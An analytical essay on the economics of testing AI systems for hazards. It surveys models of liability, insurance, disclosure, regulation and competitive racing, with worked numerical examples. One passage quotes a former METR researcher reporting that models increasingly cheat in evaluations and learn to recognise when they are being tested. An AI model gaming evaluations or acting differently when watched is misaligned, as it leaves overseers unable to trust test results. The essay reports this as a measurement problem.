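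Courts can also ask whether a firm should have known about a danger. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares strict liability with several versions of negligence, including some in which courts judge the decision to become informed. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) analyses each of these versions.

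Suppose that a product has a 10% chance of being hazardous, and that a hazardous product does harm of 100. A safeguard costs 15 and reduces that harm to 20. Without a test, the firm should not buy the safeguard, because 15 plus the remaining expected harm of 2 is more than the original expected harm of 10. If a test reveals the hazard, the firm should buy the safeguard, because 15 plus 20 is less than 100. Testing therefore reduces the expected total cost from 10 to 3.5 (10% of 35). This makes a test worth 6.5 to society, but its value to the firm depends on the legal rule.

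| Legal rule | Untested firm's expected cost | Tested firm's expected cost | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Negligence, with a duty to test when testing is worthwhile | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Negligence, judged by the care that an informed firm would take | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm actually knew | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

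The last row is the clearest case of a firm that gains by not knowing. If the firm doesn't test, it has acted reasonably on the little it knew, so it owes its victims nothing. If it tests, it has a 10% chance of learning that it must buy the safeguard, so testing adds an average of 1.5 to its costs. It would therefore turn down even a free test, although the test is worth 6.5 to society.

Judging firms by what they knew does not always reward ignorance. If the product had a 20% chance of being hazardous, even an untested firm should buy the safeguard, because it would reduce the expected harm from 20 to 4. Not testing would cost the firm 15 for certain, while testing would cost it 3 on average, so the test would be worth 12. In this example, the firm gains from ignorance only if the hazard seems too unlikely to justify precautions without further evidence. That is worrying for AI, because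 developers may think some of the worst hazards are improbable.

Judging a firm by the care that an informed firm would take can instead lead to too much testing. A firm that tests and then buys the safeguard escapes liability for the remaining harm of 20, so the test is worth 8.5 to the firm but only 6.5 to society. The firm would therefore buy the test even if it cost 7. A duty to test only when testing is worthwhile to society avoids this problem, because it would not require a test that costs 7. Shavell concluded that negligence leads to the right amount of testing and care if the rule requires or assumes the right amount of testing. Strict liability does too, if the firm can pay. But a duty to test requires the court to judge how much testing was worthwhile, which is hard for a hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure.

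Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2009), in *Negligence, Ignorance and the Demand for Liability Insurance*, consider the "reasonable person" standard that American courts usually apply, which demands the same care from everyone. Under this standard, a firm never loses by learning its risk. A firm that discovers it is dangerous has no legal reason to become more careful, because it owes nothing as long as it continues to meet the common standard. A firm that discovers it is safer than average may save money by taking less care and insuring against the claims.

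### How insurance can reward ignorance

Insurance can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability. A firm that hasn't tested pays a premium based on the average risk. If it tests, the insurer can base the premium on the result. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble *classification risk*.

Ignorance is most attractive when a firm could do little about a bad result. Suppose again that a product has a 10% chance of being hazardous, in which case it does harm of 100, but that the best safeguard reduces the total cost only to 90. An untested firm can insure fully for 10. If the firm tests, it has a 10% chance of paying 90 for the safeguard and insurance, and a 90% chance of paying nothing. Testing therefore costs 9 on average, which saves 1, but a cautious firm may still prefer to pay 10 for certain. With the earlier safeguard, which reduced the average cost to 3.5, only a firm that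 disliked risk very strongly would turn the test down.

Insurers could remove this problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe one policy in which every firm pays the same premium, and a firm whose tests show that it needs extra precautions receives a rebate to cover them. The problem is also smaller for a large company, whose shareholders can spread their money across many investments and so have less reason to fear a single loss.

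### Leaks and secret withdrawals

Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* studies harm that nobody could have known about until some early customers had suffered it. If the seller is strictly liable and pays damages equal to the harm, it has an incentive to test too much in secret. After a bad result, it can quietly drop or repair the product, which makes the public less likely to discover the harm already done. But the seller also has an incentive to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak the result.

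For example, suppose that early customers have suffered harm of 50. If the product stays on sale, the public has an 80% chance of discovering the harm, so the seller expects to pay 40. If a secret test leads the seller to withdraw the product, the chance falls to 20% and the expected payment to 10. The test saves the seller 30 at the victims' expense. But if the test result is certain to leak, the seller pays the full 50, which is 10 more than it would expect to pay without testing. Leaving aside the value of preventing future harm, the seller would test only if the chance of a leak were below 75%.

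Protecting whistle-blowers could therefore reduce testing as well as concealment. Lee finds that strict liability gives the right incentives only if damages for unknowable harm exceed the harm itself and vary with the circumstances. Immunity for such harm would be simpler and could also remove the distortion, but the early customers would get no compensation for it.

### When a regulator can fine or ban

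In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its harm. They mention OpenAI's team on long-term risks. The company promised the team 20% of its computing resources, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team. In the model, whatever the firm discovers becomes public. A regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, and it cannot impose a fine without evidence of harm.

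Suppose the product earns 10 and evidence of harm would bring a fine of 4. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that does not investigate keeps 10 and one that finds harm keeps 6, so the firm has no reason to investigate. If the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown, a firm that does not investigate earns nothing, while one that finds harm still keeps 6. The incentive to investigate disappears if the fine takes the whole profit, because the firm then earns nothing either way.

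Figueroa and colleagues show that when fines, bans and budgets are set so that the regulator decides efficiently, firms do not investigate. Getting firms to investigate requires letting the regulator make some worse decisions, such as banning products whose expected harm is small. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a capability threshold when in doubt, which has a similar effect, but unlike a regulator's ban, the company can change this policy itself.

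### How well the assumptions fit AI

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm learns its product's risk too late to make the product safer, so the test can affect only what the firm charges and what it tells buyers. AI developers test largely to decide which safeguards to use and whether to release a model, which gives them another reason to want the result. In the previous section's example, each alarm saved the firm $30 billion by preventing a harmful release. If the firm also had to disclose the alarm, and the resulting investigations and lost sales cost it $15 billion, an alarm would be worth only $15 billion. The firm would choose a sensitivity of 0.15 instead of 0.3. It would stop testing only if disclosure cost it at least $30 billion, so a developer that feared bad news would more often weaken its tests than stop testing.

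The model also assumes that customers suffer the harm and buy less when they learn of it. But much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. If customers do not care about that harm, the firm in the example of prices and demand sells the same amount whatever it discloses. Without liability, the test is then worth nothing to the firm, whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. This changes if a regulator responds to a disclosed hazard with requirements that cost the firm 0.05, while good news still brings no reward. Half of all tests find the hazard, so under mandatory disclosure a test is worth −0.025. The firm would turn down even a free test, which could not happen when buyers rewarded good news. Under voluntary disclosure, the test would still be worth nothing, so the firm would have no reason to avoid it.

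Outsiders also find it hard to verify AI test results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm can prove what it found, for example by having a reputable independent body confirm it. For AI systems, this assumption is more realistic for bad news than for good news, because a demonstration that a system can do something dangerous is much harder to dismiss than a clean result. In the original example, suppose that few firms test and that buyers believe bad news but ignore good news. A firm that must disclose earns 0.16 after a good result, the same as it would earn without testing, and 0.09 after a bad one. The average is 0.125, so the test is worth −0.035. Outside assessors could make good news more credible, but only if developers give them enough time and access.

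A duty to disclose is also hard to enforce if the firm can learn about a hazard without producing a formal result. An employee who tries a few dozen prompts in an afternoon may discover a dangerous ability and write nothing down. It is easier to check whether developers have published their testing methods, as California's Senate Bill 53 requires, than whether they have revealed everything they know.

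Outsiders may learn more from an AI developer's silence than they would in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because there are only a few leading developers and everyone knows that they test. If all but one published results on biological weapons, outsiders would suspect the one that did not. Developers also sometimes publicise bad results, as OpenAI did when it explained why it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But even a developer that cannot hide whether it tested can avoid suspicion and conceal its ignorance by running a weak test and publishing the clean result.

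Finally, a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. In the example with the safeguard, a hazardous product costs a strictly liable firm 100 without the safeguard and 35 with it. If the firm's assets are worth 35 or less, it loses everything with or without the safeguard, so it has no reason to find out whether the product is hazardous. If its assets are worth 60, its expected loss is 6 without a test and 3.5 with one, so the test is worth 2.5 to the firm instead of 6.5. The two disclosure rules are also no longer equivalent under strict liability, because customers who expect only partial compensation want to know the risk.

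Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study how to make such firms investigate before they launch a dangerous product. In their model, a firm pays only if damage occurs, and it knows more than the court does about how risky the product seemed before any investigation. They show that the court does not need the firm to report its initial view of the risk, because a liability rule can achieve just as much by basing the payment on the evidence the firm had gathered. A court could therefore charge a firm less after an accident if the firm had tested well, but only if the court could judge how good the tests were.

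Faure, Visscher and Weber (2016) conclude in *Liability for Unknown Risks* that liability can encourage research into unknown risks but can also discourage useful activities. They favour combining liability with safety regulation, since a regulator can require a test before anyone is harmed.

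## The view that rivals change what a test is worth

When firms can hide bad results, each firm that tests makes its rivals' silence look more suspicious. Rivals can also affect a developer's testing more directly, by publishing a result that makes the developer's own test unnecessary or by launching a model while the developer is still testing.

Economists analyse such situations as games of *endogenous precision*, in which each player decides how much to spend on making its information more precise, then acts on what it has learned. In an *equilibrium*, no player could gain by changing its choice while the others kept theirs.

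### Two developers and one hazard

Suppose two identical developers build systems so similar that a hazard in one is also present in the other. Knowing whether the hazard exists is worth 3 to each developer, and a test costs 2. A developer without a rival would run the test and gain 1.

If results become public, one test informs both developers. A developer that tests gains 1 whatever the other does, while one that relies on its rival's test gains 3. In one equilibrium, one developer always tests and the other never does, but identical firms have no obvious way to decide which of them should test. In the *mixed equilibrium*, each tests with a probability p that makes the other indifferent between testing and waiting. A developer gains 1 by testing and 3p on average by waiting, so p is 1/3. The probability that neither tests is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

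So adding a second developer lowers the chance that anybody tests from 100% to 56%, although twice as many firms would benefit from the result. With three developers the chance falls to 46%, and it approaches one third as the number of developers grows. Testing choices are strategic substitutes here, because a developer gains 1 from its own test if its rival does not test, but wastes 2 if the rival does.

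Now suppose that results stay private and testing takes time. A developer that skips the test takes a lead worth L from a rival that tests. One developer's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 1 | 1 − L |
| Developer skips the test | L | 0 |

If L is below 1, each developer does better by testing, whatever its rival does. If L is above 1, each does better by skipping the test. Neither then tests and both gain nothing, though each would have gained 1 if both had tested. Game theorists call this second case a *prisoner's dilemma*.

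In this game, rivalry lowers the value of a test, but the developers' testing choices are neither complements nor substitutes, because testing changes a developer's payoff by 1 − L whatever its rival does. The choices become complements if a developer loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. For example, a developer that tests alone might lose 1.5 by falling behind, while its rival gains only 0.5 because some of the impatient customers go to other suppliers. Each developer would then test if its rival tested (for a payoff of 1 rather than 0.5) and skip the test if its rival skipped it (for 0 rather than −0.5), so there are two equilibria, one in which both test and one in which neither does.

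This affects whether a joint promise to test would work. In the last example, a developer that trusts its rival to keep the promise wants to keep it too. In the prisoner's dilemma with L = 2, a developer that trusts its rival would gain 2 by breaking the promise and only 1 by keeping it.

### When rivals' knowledge makes a test more valuable

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2009), in *Knowing What Others Know*, derived a more general rule. They consider a large group of players, each of whom wants to choose an action close to a target:

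target = (1 − r)θ + r × (the others' average action).

Here θ is an unknown quantity that matters to every player. For AI developers, θ could be the severity of a hazard, and the action could be the strength of a developer's safeguards. The number r, which is always below 1, describes how the others' actions affect the target. When its rivals strengthen their safeguards, a developer wants stronger safeguards if r is positive and weaker ones if r is negative. A player's loss is the square of the distance between its action and the target.

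If the others' average action rises by k when θ rises by 1, the target rises by 1 − r + rk. An error in estimating θ therefore causes an error (1 − r + rk) times as large in estimating the target, and the loss grows with the square of that error. So the value of a signal about θ is proportional to (1 − r + rk)².

The size of k depends on how much the others know. Let R be the reliability of their signals, the share of a signal's variance that comes from θ rather than noise. Players respond less to less reliable signals, so their actions reflect only a fraction R of the change in the target. This gives k = R(1 − r + rk), which rearranges to k = R(1 − r)/(1 − rR). Substituting this into (1 − r + rk)² gives the factor by which the others' knowledge scales the value of a developer's own signal.

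| Reliability R of the others' signals | Factor if r = 0.5 | Factor if r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If r is positive, a test is worth more to a developer when its rivals are well informed. Their safeguards follow the hazard closely, so a severe hazard gives the developer two reasons to strengthen its own. If r is negative, a severe hazard is still a reason to strengthen safeguards, but the rivals' response to it is a reason to weaken them. The developer's best choice then changes less with the hazard, so knowing the hazard is worth less. Hellwig and Veldkamp show that a firm that wants to do the opposite of its rivals would rather learn what they don't know than what they do.

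The effect on testing can be large. Suppose the prior has a precision of 1 and each further unit of precision costs 0.04. If R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a developer with r = 0.5 should increase the precision of its own test from 2.3 to 3.5. A developer with r = −0.5 should reduce it from 5.0 to 4.2.

Hellwig and Veldkamp do not discuss AI, so choosing the sign of r for a given case takes some judgment. A positive r seems likely for how long to delay a release or which requests a model should refuse, because a developer loses customers if it is much stricter than its rivals and attracts blame if it is much laxer. A negative r seems likely where one developer's caution makes it more profitable or less harmful for another to take risks. If most developers refuse to sell a model that can break into computers, the one that still sells it can charge more. The same two companies could therefore face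 a positive r for one hazard and a negative r for another.

The kind of test also matters. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) considers players who must either learn θ exactly or learn nothing. With r = 0.5 and a prior precision of 1, learning θ is worth 0.25 to a player if nobody else learns it and 1 if everybody else does. At any cost between these two values, there is one equilibrium in which everyone tests and another in which no one does. One industry could therefore test while another with the same technology and costs does not.

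If players can instead buy any amount of precision, and their errors are independent, there is only one equilibrium. Hellwig and Veldkamp show that when everyone has precision τ, and the prior has a precision of 1, another unit is worth

((1 − r)/((1 − r)τ + 1))².

This value falls steadily as τ rises, so it equals a given cost at only one point, which is τ = 3 when r = 0.5 and the cost is 0.04. AI testing may be closer to the all-or-nothing case, because a small amount of testing is sometimes worthless, as Radner and Stiglitz showed. In that case, developers choose between testing very little and testing a lot, which makes it easier for an industry to settle at the lower level.

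Several equilibria can also appear when developers use the same tests. Hellwig and Veldkamp compare this to readers of a single newspaper who choose how many pages to read. If r is positive, a page is more useful when others read it too, because it helps a reader predict what they will do as well as what is true. With the same numbers as before, any precision between 1.5 and 4 can now persist, as long as everyone expects it. This suggests that AI developers who want to act alike may choose the same benchmarks and so overlook the same hazards. If r is negative, each developer prefers tests that the others have not run.

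Results that a government or an outside laboratory publishes have a similar effect. According to *Impacts of Public Information* (2022), better public information leads players to gather less of their own. Total information can fall as a result, but only if the players' actions are complements.

Hellwig and Veldkamp assume so many players that no single one matters, but frontier AI has only a few leading developers. Denti (2016) lets players choose how closely their signals follow the signals of others. In games where players want to coordinate, he finds that they have a strong incentive to learn what others know, and that this incentive weakens as the number of players grows and each one matters less. AI developers might therefore devote a good part of their effort to finding out what their rivals believe, which does not by itself reveal anything new about the hazard.

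### Testing in secret and testing in view

So far, we have assumed that a developer chooses its testing without considering how rivals would react to seeing it. Hauk and Hurkens (2001), in *Secret information acquisition in Cournot markets*, compare *overt* acquisition, in which rivals see how much a firm has invested in information before they act, with *covert* acquisition, in which they do not. In their model, firms choose how much to produce, and when one firm produces more, the others want to produce less, which corresponds to a negative r.

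For example, suppose demand is equally likely to be 72 or 48, the price equals demand minus the total output of two firms, and production is free. A firm that does not know demand produces 20. If only one firm learns demand, it produces 26 when demand is high and 14 when it is low, which raises its expected profit by 36. If the second firm then learns demand too, and the first firm knows this, both produce 24 or 16, and the second firm's expected profit rises by 16. If the first firm does not know, it still produces 26 or 14, and the second firm gains only 9.

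The visible decision is worth more because the informed firm, knowing that its rival is informed too, responds less strongly to changes in demand and leaves more of the market to the second firm. If learning demand costs 12, the second firm would therefore learn it openly but might not in secret. Secrecy allows two equilibria, one in which only one firm learns and one in which both do. Hauk and Hurkens prove that when firms can choose any level of precision, they buy less of it in secret but earn more, because none of them spends money to influence the others.

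A developer can also be worse off if others see it test. Hauk and Hurkens describe a simple game that can be retold with two developers. The rival can wait and earn 2, or launch a product that depends on the developer's system. Launching earns the rival 3 if the developer handles a hazard correctly and 0 if it does not. If the rival waits, the developer earns 4 for handling the hazard correctly and 2 for getting it wrong, but these payoffs fall to 1 and 0 if the rival launches. Without a test, the developer guesses correctly 60% of the time.

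If the rival can see that the developer has not tested, launching is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the rival, so it waits, and the developer earns 3.2 on average. If the rival sees that the developer has tested, it launches, and the developer earns 1. The developer would therefore publicly turn down a free test. If testing is secret, the developer cannot benefit from turning the test down, because the rival knows that the developer would do better to look at the result and so launches anyway.

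AI developers are somewhere between the two cases. Competitors can read a developer's published results, but they can rarely check how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. The parts of testing that are hardest to observe, such as elicitation, therefore have little influence on what competitors do. Whether this leads the developer to do less of that work depends on how competitors would react if they could see it.

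Rivals may also infer what a developer has learned by watching what it does next. *Information Acquisition, Signaling and Learning in Duopoly* (Jeitschko, Liu and Wang, 2016) finds that, in a market with two firms, the firms buy less precise information if their later prices reveal it. Each firm distorts its prices to influence what its rival believes, which makes the information less valuable. Similarly, competitors could infer from a long delay before a launch that a developer's tests went badly. The paper also finds that firms earn more if a trade association gathers the information for all of them, and customers may gain as well.

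Even when testing improves decisions, developers may be no better off. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, analyse games in which players secretly choose what to learn, at a cost. In the worst case, the information costs players as much as it is worth to them. An analyst who saw their better decisions but treated the information as free would overstate their gain.

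### Releasing early or waiting for a rival's experience

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) applies these ideas to the timing of AI releases. In its model, two developers can each release a system now or wait for one period. A developer that waits can test its system for free before deciding whether to release it. A developer that releases now learns from experience whether its system is safe, and can withdraw it if it is unsafe. If the system is safe, the developer keeps more than half of the market even after its rival arrives.

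Suppose both systems share the same hazard, which has a probability of 20%. A safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market. A hazardous one costs its seller 5, or 2.5 each if both developers sell it. Both periods count equally, and the test always finds the hazard. A developer without a rival would test before releasing, because it would expect to earn 0.8 that way and only 0.6 by releasing immediately (0.8 in each period, minus an expected loss of 1).

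With two developers, the result depends on how much of the market an early developer keeps when its rival arrives later.

| Share kept by an early developer | If rival waits: release now or wait | If rival releases now: release now or wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.44 or 0.40 | 0.30 or 0.16 | Both release now |
| 70% | 0.36 or 0.40 | 0.30 or 0.24 | Both release now, or both wait |
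| 60% | 0.28 or 0.40 | 0.30 or 0.32 | Both wait |

If early developers keep 80% of the market, both developers release now and earn 0.30 each, though they would earn 0.40 each if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It happens even though the test is free and perfect, because using it takes time and a developer loses market share by waiting. A developer in this position would pay nothing for a better test.

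If early developers keep 70%, each prefers to wait if its rival waits. A race can still begin because each fears that the other is about to release, which Choi and colleagues call the fear of missing out. This is the situation with two equilibria from the beginning of the section, so a credible promise to wait could prevent the race. In all three rows, waiting is worth 0.10 more to a developer if its rival waits too, so delays for testing are complements in this example.

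Developers are more likely to race when their systems are similar. The hazards then tend to go together, so a developer with a safe system can expect its rival to have one too, which makes a head start worth more. If the two hazards were independent, the gain from keeping 80% of the market would no longer make early release the better choice in every case, and both developers waiting would also be an equilibrium. Choi and colleagues point out that many AI systems derive from a small number of underlying models, which makes shared hazards more likely.

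The developers' incentives change if the test is weak. Suppose an early developer keeps 60% of the market and the test finds only half of hazards. If both wait, each earns 0.025, because the test misses so much. If one releases now, it earns 0.28, and the other earns 0.32 by waiting to see what happens. One developer therefore releases and the other waits, though each would prefer to be the one that waits. A rival's early release now makes a developer less eager to release, so delays have changed from complements to substitutes.

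With a test that finds 88% of hazards, both developers wait. Together they would earn 0.60 if one of them went first and 0.57 if neither did, but neither would gain enough from going first to do it. A better test can therefore either encourage or discourage an early release, and Choi and colleagues find that better tests do not consistently increase or reduce races to the bottom.

A wait that is too long for the developers may still be right for society, because the figures 0.60 and 0.57 don't include harm to outsiders. Choi and colleagues show that if this harm is large, and the later period does not matter too much more than the earlier one, society does best when neither developer releases early. They also assume that withdrawing a hazardous system ends the harm. If it does not, an early release is worth less as an experiment, and learning from a rival's release involves more harm to everyone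 else.

The model explains when developers use a test, but the test's precision is fixed and free. The model therefore cannot show how much developers would spend on improving that precision, except when an early release is so attractive that they would not use even a perfect test. The two developers in the model are also identical, although a leader and a follower could have very different reasons to wait.

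### Warnings that rivals distrust

A developer that finds a serious hazard may want its rivals to slow down too. But they have a reason to doubt its warning, because a developer that is falling behind would benefit if everyone else paused.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two competing laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, the laboratories fall into a *hysteresis trap*, a situation that persists even after the evidence no longer supports it. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act. As a result, even compelling warnings don't lead the two to act together.

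The problem is worse when developers choose which evidence to show, as a separate calculation illustrates. In an earlier example, a test catches 80% of hazardous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones, so an alarm raises the estimated probability that a model is hazardous from 10% to 64%. Suppose a rival thinks the developer would also announce an alarm half the time when the test raised none. The rival would then expect an announcement from 90% of developers with hazardous models and 52.5% of those with harmless ones. After an announcement, it should raise its estimate from 10% to only 16%, even if the developer is telling the truth.

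The model also implies that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify it themselves. A rival that already has similar tests, or a similar AI model to run them on, can check a claim quickly and knows that the developer expects it to. This suggests that testing choices can be complements, because a developer's evidence has more influence on a rival that has also invested in testing. But this is an inference, because the laboratories in the model choose only whether to act and what to disclose, not how much to test.

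The same distrust affects how much a test is worth to the developer that runs it. If rivals would pause after a credible warning, the developer could respond to a hazard without falling behind, so it would have more reason to look for one. If they would dismiss the warning as a trick, the developer must choose between pausing alone and releasing a system it now knows is dangerous. For some developers, neither option would be better than what they would have done without the test.

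### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that developers in a race do not necessarily become more careful as the possible disaster becomes larger. Tan models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to perform every human cognitive task. A catastrophe would harm both players equally, whichever of them caused it.

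Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of the value that the second player receives. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not contain D.

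For example, let V be 20, π be 0.8, I be 8 and S be 0.1. If each player loses 50 in a catastrophe, the leader expects −3.6 and the follower −8.4. Both expect a loss, but leading is better by 4.8. If each loses 500 instead, the leader expects −93.6 and the follower −98.4, so leading is still better by 4.8. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It grows as D rises, because a larger catastrophe makes deployment unprofitable in more cases without reducing the advantage of leading.

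Tan's model does not include a choice about testing, but the cancellation supports an inference about it. If a player would make the same decision for any value of D, research into the size of the catastrophe would have no private value for that decision. In a related argument, Tan expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race, even if they convince the players that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

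A test of whether the system is dangerous can keep its value even when research into the extent of the harm has none, because the threshold still depends on π, the probability that the system is safe. If a test lowered π from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 25, and a player facing a value of 20 would no longer want to lead. The player would hold back because an unsafe system is less likely to earn anything, and the harm to everyone else would still play no part in the decision.

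D also affects the decision if the players believe their systems differ in safety. A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If the difference is 5 percentage points, the premium is 2.5 when D is 50 and 25 when D is 500. Fear of a larger catastrophe therefore makes this player more eager to deploy. A fair comparison of the two systems could be valuable here, because it might show that the supposed difference does not exist.

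The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player does not. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, it would be worth 0 instead of −8.4, and the player in the example would wait. Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, in which holding back preserves peace and the threshold for a first strike rises with the destructiveness of war. He also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model describes players who can still choose whether to race, whereas Tan's players are already racing. So the value of knowing how large the danger is depends heavily on whether developers believe their own restraint would stop anyone else.

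### Models of speed and safety spending

Several other models of the AI race concern how fast developers move or how much they spend on safety. The developers in these models do not choose how well to measure a hazard, though people often cite the models as evidence that competition reduces testing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a race in which developers choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, while their safety effort stays fixed. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing developers pass through a critical period of AI progress in 18 months, and a common rule on research shares would stretch that to 69 months. Most of the pressure to hurry comes from the prize for arriving first. In the model, the safety audits that six companies accepted in September 2026 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence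 do not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is also about speed. Two firms can move at a safe pace or race ahead, and each learns only after a delay that the other has started racing. If the safe pace is 60% of full speed and discovery takes six months, a firm that breaks an agreement to keep to the safe pace gains a lasting lead equal to 2.4 months of work at full speed. No such agreement can survive this kind of delay if the risk of disaster is low enough, but if the risk is high enough, one can hold however long discovery takes. It is also always an equilibrium for both firms to race.

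*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to devote a larger share to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Testing could be part of their safety work, but the model does not separate it from work that directly makes a system safer.

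The table lists what the players choose in each of the main models, including the one by Figueroa and colleagues from the previous section.

| Model | What the players choose | Is the amount of learning a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hellwig and Veldkamp | How much to learn, then an action | Yes |
| Hauk and Hurkens | How much to learn, then output | Yes |
| Figueroa and colleagues | Development or investigation of harm | Yes |
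| Choi and colleagues | When to release | No, the test is free and its precision fixed |
| *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | Whether to act and what to disclose | No |
| Tan | When to deploy | No |
| Gan | Share of computing used for research | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | No |

Pressure to hurry can affect testing and other safety work differently. A safeguard reduces harm even if the developer has already decided to release, while a test helps only if its result could change what the developer does. Suppose a race makes a developer certain to release its model next month. The developer may still pay for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, because the filter will lower its expected losses. It has no reason to pay for a test of whether the model is too dangerous to release, though it may still pay for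 one that shows which requests the filter should block. A race could therefore change what developers test for as well as how much they test. Determining whether competition has in fact shortened testing requires evidence from release records and experiments.

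## The view that the limit is measurement, not motive

According to the three views so far, developers test too little because they would gain too little from better tests. A fourth view is that developers already have strong reasons to find out how dangerous their systems are, but that more staff, computing and time no longer make their measurements much more precise.

### Why developers would want to know

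Customers will pay for many of the abilities that make a system dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company protect its network or help a criminal break into it. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, which the company announced in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company rates "Critical" for cyber risk, is also one of its two most capable releases for cybersecurity work, according to a statement that thezvi quotes. To sell such a model, a developer has to find out what it can do, and its safety team benefits from the same elicitation.

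Doubts about safety can also delay products. thezvi quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in August 2026 that the company had slowed some training to strengthen security and was holding its largest planned run while smaller ones tested the safeguards. He expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI development". If he is right, a developer that can measure danger better can develop AI faster.

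Businesses that install AI systems, and many of the people who build them, want evidence that the systems are safe. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company in November 2026. A firm that wanted to stay ignorant of its systems' dangers would have little reason to invite them, unless it could limit what they saw.

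The claim that danger is hard to measure comes mostly from people who run tests. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "there is a crisis in benchmarking". Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers both the motive for measuring and the difficulty of doing it. It begins, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it."

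Developers have a stronger commercial motive to test for some hazards than for others. Security firms will buy a model that finds software flaws, but there is no lawful market for help with biological weapons. A sales team also needs to know what a model usually does rather than the worst it might do, which is what a safety team needs to know.

### When more money buys little precision

In the earlier example, the firm could buy a test with sensitivity q for $5q² billion. Each alarm saved it $30 billion, and it chose a sensitivity of 0.3. If the firm bore more of the harm, so that each alarm saved it $60 billion, the test would be worth $6q billion and the firm would choose a sensitivity of 0.6.

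Now suppose that the cost is Cq¹⁰, because each improvement is much harder than the last. The slope of the cost is then 10Cq⁹, so doubling the value of an alarm multiplies the firm's best q by 2^(1/9), or about 1.08. The table uses a C for which the firm again starts from 0.3.

| | Cost rises with q² | Cost rises with q¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if an alarm saves $30 billion | 0.30 | 0.30 |
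| Spending on the test | $450 million | $90 million |
| Sensitivity if an alarm saves $60 billion | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Spending on the test | $1.8 billion | $194 million |

With the steeper cost, doubling what the firm has at stake more than doubles its spending but hardly improves the test. If developers are in this position, making them liable for more of the harm would lead them to spend more on testing without learning much more from it.

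Poor measurement can explain why tests have low precision, but explaining why a developer would release a system after a weak test also requires one of the other views. The planner in the same example would release only after a clean result from a test with a sensitivity above 0.53. On the steep curve, such a test would cost about $27 billion, more than the release is worth, so the planner would hold the system back without testing it. A developer that releases a system after a weak test must therefore bear less of the harm than the planner counts, or think the danger is smaller than the planner does.

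### What a realistic test costs

Whether costs rise this steeply depends on the test. Testers pay for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that a model reads or writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that developers' fast release cycles leave less time to run them.

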